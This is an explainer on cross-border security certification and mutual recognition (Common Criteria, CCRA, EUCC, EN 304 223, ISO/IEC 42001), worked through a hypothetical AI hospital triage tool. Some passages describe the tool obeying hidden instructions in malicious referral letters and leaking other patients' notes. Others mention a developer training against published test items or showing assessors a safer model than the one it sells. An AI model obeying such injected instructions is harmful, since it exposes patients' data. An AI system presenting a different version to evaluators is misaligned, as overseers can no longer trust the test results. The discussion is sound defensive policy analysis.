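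News of a break-in has to reach customers faster than this. Under the UK bill, a cloud provider would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. It would then have to identify and tell the customers likely to have suffered harm, Business Quarter explains. If the cloud provider's customer is the integrator, the warning may stop there. Even if the integrator does pass it on, but takes another 72 hours, the hospital could learn of the break-in six days after the cloud provider did. The hospital's contract should therefore require the integrator to forward such warnings immediately.

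### Small suppliers

If a small data company's 20 customers split a $40,000 assessment of the company, each would pay $2,000, but each would prefer to let the others pay. An industry body could solve this by collecting the $2,000 from each customer.

The integrator could also reduce what needs checking by having the data company's staff prepare the records inside the integrator's protected system, so that the records need not be stored on the data company's own machines. An assessor who has already tested that system would then have to check only where the data company got its records, how accurately it labelled them, and what its staff can change.

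## Accepting one country's assessment in another

Many of the hospital's suppliers are likely to be foreign, and some will already have paid for an assessment in their own country. If the hospital's country accepts the result, the supplier avoids a second assessment and the assessors can assess other suppliers instead. Governments and standards bodies often promise that their schemes will be "interoperable", a word with at least four meanings, only one of which requires a country to accept a foreign certificate.

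### Four meanings of "interoperable"

| Meaning | What two countries have agreed | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Words such as "model" and "provenance" mean the same in both | What suppliers have to do |
| Mapped requirements | A table pairs each requirement in one standard with the closest one in the other | Whether a supplier that passes one would pass the other |
| Comparable test results | Two laboratories that test the same product will probably reach the same finding | Whether the law accepts a foreign finding |
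| Legal acceptance | Authorities must treat a foreign certificate like a domestic one | How strict the tests were |

Each of these can exist without the others. Two countries may refuse each other's certificates for political reasons even if their tests are nearly identical, and allies may accept each other's certificates without having compared their tests.

### Why a mapping table does not make results equivalent

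The European standard EN 304 223 requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share. The highest level of CMMC requires suppliers to verify the integrity of essential software with signatures or a root of trust. A mapping table could reasonably list both in one row labelled "software integrity".

Suppose the developer of the triage tool's case-matching model publishes a hash beside every download but loads models onto its own servers without checking them. The developer would meet the European requirement but fail the American one. A rival that checks a signature on every server but shares its models without hashes would meet only the American requirement.

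Two countries can have identical requirements and issue certificates that look the same, even though one country's assessors are much more likely to find a failure. Suppose both countries require a signature check on every machine, but one country's assessors test 59 machines at random and the other's test five. If 5% of a large supplier's machines lack the check, the first group has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them and the second has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5).

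Mapping tables still help suppliers see what evidence they can reuse and what they still have to gather. But a regulator that accepts a certificate because of a mapping table assumes that the two countries' tests match, not just their written requirements.

### How a certificate crosses a border

The main precedent for mutual recognition is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's Common Criteria certificates.

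Suppose an American company makes the firewall that protects the triage tool's servers. The company picks one of nine approved American laboratories, which the US standards agency has accredited. Together they write a security target, a list of the security claims the laboratory will check. They base it on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The laboratory tests the firewall, searches for known flaws and writes a report. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs, reviews the report and issues a certificate. A British hospital can rely on the certificate without a new test because the UK belongs to the arrangement.

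The UK has no authority over NIAP, so the arrangement relies on members to inspect one another. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, it undergoes the procedure in the CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020), in which foreign experts watch its officials oversee real evaluations. The experts must follow at least two evaluations, according to *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) from CSEC, Sweden's certification authority. The country undergoes periodic reviews after it joins.

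A single arrangement takes much less negotiation than separate two-way agreements. Twenty countries that issue certificates would need 190 of these to recognise one another (20 × 19 / 2). But a single arrangement also lets a supplier seek certification in the most lenient country. If each of the 20 had an independent 5% chance of being lax, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was (1 − 0.95^20), and all the others would accept its certificates.

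### Who belongs, and how far recognition goes

The arrangement had 38 members in spring 2026, according to Tech Observer's *India to Lead Global IT Security Standards Body for Two Years* (2026). Twenty of them, including the United States, India, Japan and Germany, can issue certificates, and the other 18 only accept them. The total may have grown since, because new members were due to sign on 29 September, according to the ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*. China and Russia are not on the CCRA's list of members.

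Common Criteria evaluations have seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how deeply the laboratory examined a product. Members have to recognise results only up to EAL2. The main exception is for products that meet a collaborative protection profile, written by an international group and endorsed by the arrangement's members, where recognition can reach EAL4. According to the CCRA's *Certified Products*, any other certificate at EAL3 or above counts as EAL2 abroad. The BSI, Germany's certification authority, prints a note beside the logo on each certificate to show how far recognition extends, as its *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains.

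In 2006, recognition covered everything up to EAL4, but the members narrowed it in 2014. At higher levels, evaluators examine more of a product's design and need more judgement, so two laboratories are less likely to agree. Collaborative profiles reduce this problem by specifying the tests as well as the requirements. Governments are also reluctant to depend on foreigners for their most sensitive equipment. In the US, only the National Security Agency tested products at EAL5 and above, according to UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture slides.

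The limit affects many products. Members certified 382 products in 2024, about half of them at EAL4 or above, according to *CC Statistics 2024*, a report by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec. Many of their suppliers paid for a depth of testing that other members do not have to recognise. Security chips were the largest group in Europe, network devices in North America, and printers and similar devices in Asia and Australia. None of the five most common profiles was for AI.

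### The record on time, cost and security

The available figures on cost are old. The UT Austin slides put an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. A Cisco director said that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006). If the triage tool's model changed every month, a certificate that took ten months to obtain would describe a version ten releases old.

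Each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, according to NIAP officials cited in GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006). But suppliers could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Ten of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the list of these products lacked the latest versions.

GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting data on flaws and fixes to show whether the evaluations worked. NIAP officials said confidentiality agreements between laboratories and suppliers made this difficult. NIAP was still not collecting the data in August 2010, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. Countries have shared certificates under the arrangement for decades, but it provides little evidence that certified products suffer fewer break-ins.

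According to the CCRA's *News and Events*, the UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it thought evaluations of individual products were becoming less relevant to security and because few British developers wanted them. It still accepts certificates from other members.

A more recent case shows how recognition can spread a mistake. In October 2023, a laboratory searched for known flaws in two Ivanti products that control network access. Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws in January 2024 and three more by 8 February. The laboratory searched again and did some retesting on 6 February, two days before Ivanti disclosed the fifth flaw. NIAP certified both products on 23 February, and its officials later said they had not known about the fifth flaw.

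The US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) found that NIAP did not have to search for new flaws before issuing a certificate, and that suppliers and laboratories could choose which features to test. Two products were still on NIAP's approved list on 30 July 2025, 17 months after certification, because officials believed no policy allowed them to remove the products. NIAP also adds the products it certifies to an international list, so foreign buyers could have relied on the same certificates. Countries that recognise each other's certificates therefore need a way to withdraw them as quickly as they accept them.

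### How the EU's scheme fits in

The EU now has its own scheme, EUCC, based on the Common Criteria. It is voluntary and builds on an older agreement that 17 EU countries used, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*. A certificate from one EU country counts in all of them. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which the regulation on EUR-Lex ties to the Common Criteria's five grades of vulnerability analysis. A laboratory needs accreditation for either level, and for "high" it also needs permission from a national authority.

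EUCC replaced the national schemes, which had to stop issuing certificates after 27 February 2026. Private companies can issue certificates under EUCC, but the CCRA requires a government body to issue or supervise each one. To meet the CCRA requirement, Sweden's national authority, CSEC, first licenses the private company and then reviews the evidence for each certificate meant to be recognised abroad. The certificate can carry the CCRA mark only if CSEC is satisfied, but it remains valid in the EU either way.

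The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls this a short-term solution and says full mutual recognition does not exist yet. The mark also does not change the CCRA's limits, so a product with a "high" certificate could count at its full level in France but only as EAL2 in Japan.

### What Cybersecurity Act 2 would change in certification

ENISA drafted the EUCC certification scheme in 2020, but certification bodies could not issue certificates until February 2025. In *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission describes the EU's certification framework as "stalled". Its proposal would set a default limit of 12 months for developing a new scheme, according to a European Commission web page. ENISA would prepare each scheme, and the Commission could adopt it after consulting governments and other interested parties. The proposal also includes a procedure for keeping existing schemes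 up to date.

*Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* (Pingen, 2026) explains that certification would remain voluntary, even for companies that use the proposed certificate of overall security to prove compliance with EU laws. A separate amendment, adopted in January 2025, allows future schemes for security audits and penetration testing. A hospital might therefore one day be able to ask a foreign penetration tester for an EU certificate.

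Twelve months might be long enough to write a scheme for signed model files, but probably not one for a model's resistance to hidden instructions, because laboratories have not agreed on how to measure that resistance. A deadline could even make recognition less reliable if officials met it by leaving the tests vague.

### From the UK code to a European standard

AI has a shared security standard, but countries have no equivalent of the CCRA for accepting each other's AI test results. The standard began as a UK government code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which built on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies. After a 2024 consultation, the government published the code in January 2025. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that spring and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The UK planned to update its own code to match,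 according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification, but national standards bodies vote on a European standard. They must then publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. EN 304 223 therefore gained wide formal adoption when it changed from a specification to a standard, but that adoption does not oblige suppliers to follow it.

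It is hard to tell who uses EN 304 223. There does not seem to be a public register of suppliers that comply. The UK government supports the standard most clearly, but in January 2026 its technology department was still trying to make companies aware of it. The EU plans to use a different standard, from CEN and CENELEC, for high-risk systems under the AI Act, so a supplier that meets EN 304 223 will still have to show that it complies with the act.

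Countries that adopt EN 304 223 will share terms and requirements, but they won't have comparable results until they also agree on tests.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A foreign supplier may instead show the hospital a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to make decisions about AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. It decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it explains why.

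ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds to the general rules for auditors of management systems, which forbid certifiers from consulting on the systems they certify. The auditors must understand AI as well as auditing, and the certifier must give them enough time to do the work.

Suppose the integrator has such a certificate. The auditor saw that the integrator had identified hidden instructions as a risk, put an engineer in charge of it and tested every release. In the latest test, the triage tool obeyed hidden instructions in four of 50 malicious letters (8%). The integrator recorded the result, decided that the risk was acceptable and released the tool. The management system may have worked exactly as documented, but the hospital still has a tool that sometimes obeys malicious letters.

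A product test would have revealed that figure. The certificate shows that someone is responsible for the problem, which helps when the hospital wants it fixed, but it doesn't show how well this version of the tool works.

Management-system certificates are fairly easy to use in other countries. Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognise one another's work in this area, and the auditor does not need a copy of the model. Buyers may rely on these certificates too much because better evidence about the product is harder to get from abroad.

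### What stops countries from accepting results

An assessor needs a model's weights to run the deepest tests. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. If the United States put export controls on a model's weights, a British assessor might need a licence to examine them. The model company might also refuse access, because the assessor could lose the weights or its own government could secretly order it to copy them.

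Governments also withhold information from each other. The published report on the Ivanti certificates redacts what the National Security Agency had decided about the products a month before they were certified. A marking on the report bars foreigners from receiving the full version, so other members of the arrangement, who were supposed to trust the certificates, can't read part of the case against them.

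Data can be as hard to share as model weights. A country may restrict the transfer of patient records abroad, so a foreign assessor might have to test with invented records. Alternatively, a local assessor could run the test on real records and send only the totals abroad.

Disclosure laws can also conflict. One country might require an assessor to report a newly discovered flaw to the government within two days, while the supplier's country forbids anyone to share the details abroad. The assessor could not obey both laws, and a cautious supplier would deny that assessor access.

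Distrust between states can block recognition even if the tests are good. China has its own certification system and requires some of its certificates for market access, according to *Whos who in CN Comformity Assessment* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A company that sells in both China and the United States may therefore need two assessments of the same product. Even CCRA members do not rely on certificates alone. For example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers to consider a supplier's reputation and country of origin too.

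*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States. One of their shared priorities is secure access for independent evaluators. But the document sets research priorities and does not commit any government to accept another's findings.

The 18 members that only accept certificates have to trust foreign results, and their suppliers, without laboratories at home, must pay for evaluations abroad. Ukraine joined in June 2025 and wants to issue certificates itself. One condition is that it takes part in the arrangement's governing bodies, according to ICTIP, the Ukrainian institute helping to build the country's certification system. A new scheme may have few products to certify, which makes it hard to keep skilled evaluators busy. Poland and Qatar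 gained the right to issue certificates in early 2023, but in 2024 Poland certified two products and Qatar one, according to jtsec.

### A model trained in one country, hosted in a second and sold in a third

Suppose an American company trains the language model for the triage tool and runs it on a cloud provider's servers in Sweden. An integrator sells the tool to a hospital in London. The hospital could receive evidence from all three countries.

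| Evidence | Country | How far the hospital can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model's behaviour | United States | As useful information, though no recognition agreement covers them |
| The model company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | United States | For how the company manages AI |
| EUCC certificate for the data centre's firewall | Sweden | Up to the CCRA's limit, if the certificate carries the mark |
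| Signed replies from the chips | Sweden | The tool can check them itself |
| Tests of the assembled tool | UK | Fully, for the version and attacks tested |

The hospital first needs to make sure that all this evidence concerns the same model. The American assessor might have tested one version while the Swedish servers run another. To prevent this, the assessor could record the fingerprint of the weights it tested in a signed report. The servers would then report the fingerprint of the weights they load, and the triage tool would compare the two before sending any patient notes. The American company would not have to give British officials access to the weights.

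Remote attestation currently mainly proves which firmware a chip is running, so the cloud provider would need trusted software that measures the weights as well. Matching fingerprints also don't show that the American tests were any good. The UK could send someone to watch the tests, or repeat a sample of them through the tool's ordinary interface.

Suppose the British assessor then discovers that a phrase in a referral letter makes the tool reveal other patients' notes. Only the American company can retrain the model, and export rules might limit what it can tell the British assessor about the repair. The integrator can restrict the tool's permissions much sooner. The hospital's contract should let the hospital demand that restriction, or switch the tool off, based on the British test alone. Otherwise the hospital might have to wait for officials in three countries to agree on whose finding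 counts.

Much of the applicable law depends on where the tool is sold. If the hospital were in Dublin instead of London, the EU's AI Act could apply. Article 39 of that act lets a foreign assessment body do the work of an EU-approved one only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The American report could therefore have no legal force as an EU assessment, even if the model and the Swedish servers it describes were the same.

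### Which remedies would help

Common test suites address the main weakness of mapping tables. The ND iTC's *Evaluation Activities for Network Device cPP* (2025) gives laboratories a shared set of evaluation activities for network devices. People from industry, governments, laboratories and universities wrote it. A similar document from the Application Software iTC explains that some of these test documents are mandatory, and that the CCRA recognises the resulting certificates.

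AI assessors could copy this for signatures, file formats and tool permissions. To test for hidden instructions, countries should share their method but keep their test letters secret, since a developer could train a model to resist a published list. They would also have to allow for chance. If a model obeys the hidden instructions in 2% of letters, two countries testing 300 letters each would find six failures on average, but one might count three and the other nine. Pooling their results would give 12 out of 600, a more precise estimate than either alone.

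Witnessed tests are the best way to assess a model when access to its weights is restricted. A foreign assessor could visit the model company, choose the test letters that morning and watch the results without copying anything. This would be expensive if 20 countries each sent someone, so several could share a witness. Export rules might still limit what the witness may see. The witness would also have to confirm the model's fingerprint, because otherwise the company could demonstrate a safer version than the one it sells.

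Partial recognition lets countries cooperate where their tests are most reliable. The CCRA's limits are one example, and ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, which covers only certificates from evaluations with a fixed time limit, is another. For AI suppliers, countries could start by recognising each other's tests of chips, signed files and permissions, and keep their own tests of model behaviour until laboratories get similar results. This would save less money than full recognition, but a bad foreign test would do less damage.

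Local add-ons cover needs that the shared test leaves out. The NSA's *CSfC Components List*, for example, sets requirements beyond the ordinary American profile for some products that the agency approves for certain uses. The London hospital would also have good reason for an add-on. A triage model that did well on American notes may have been trained on text that uses "acetaminophen" and "epinephrine" much more often than "paracetamol" and "adrenaline", and British nurses use different abbreviations.

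But add-ons can bring back the duplication that recognition is meant to remove. Suppose a full assessment costs $135,000 and a supplier sells in five countries. Five separate assessments would cost $675,000, while one assessment and four add-ons at $15,000 each would cost $195,000. If each add-on cost $100,000, the total would be $535,000 and most of the saving would be lost. A recognition agreement should therefore require each country to state which local difference its add-on tests, and let other members challenge any add-on that repeats the shared assessment.
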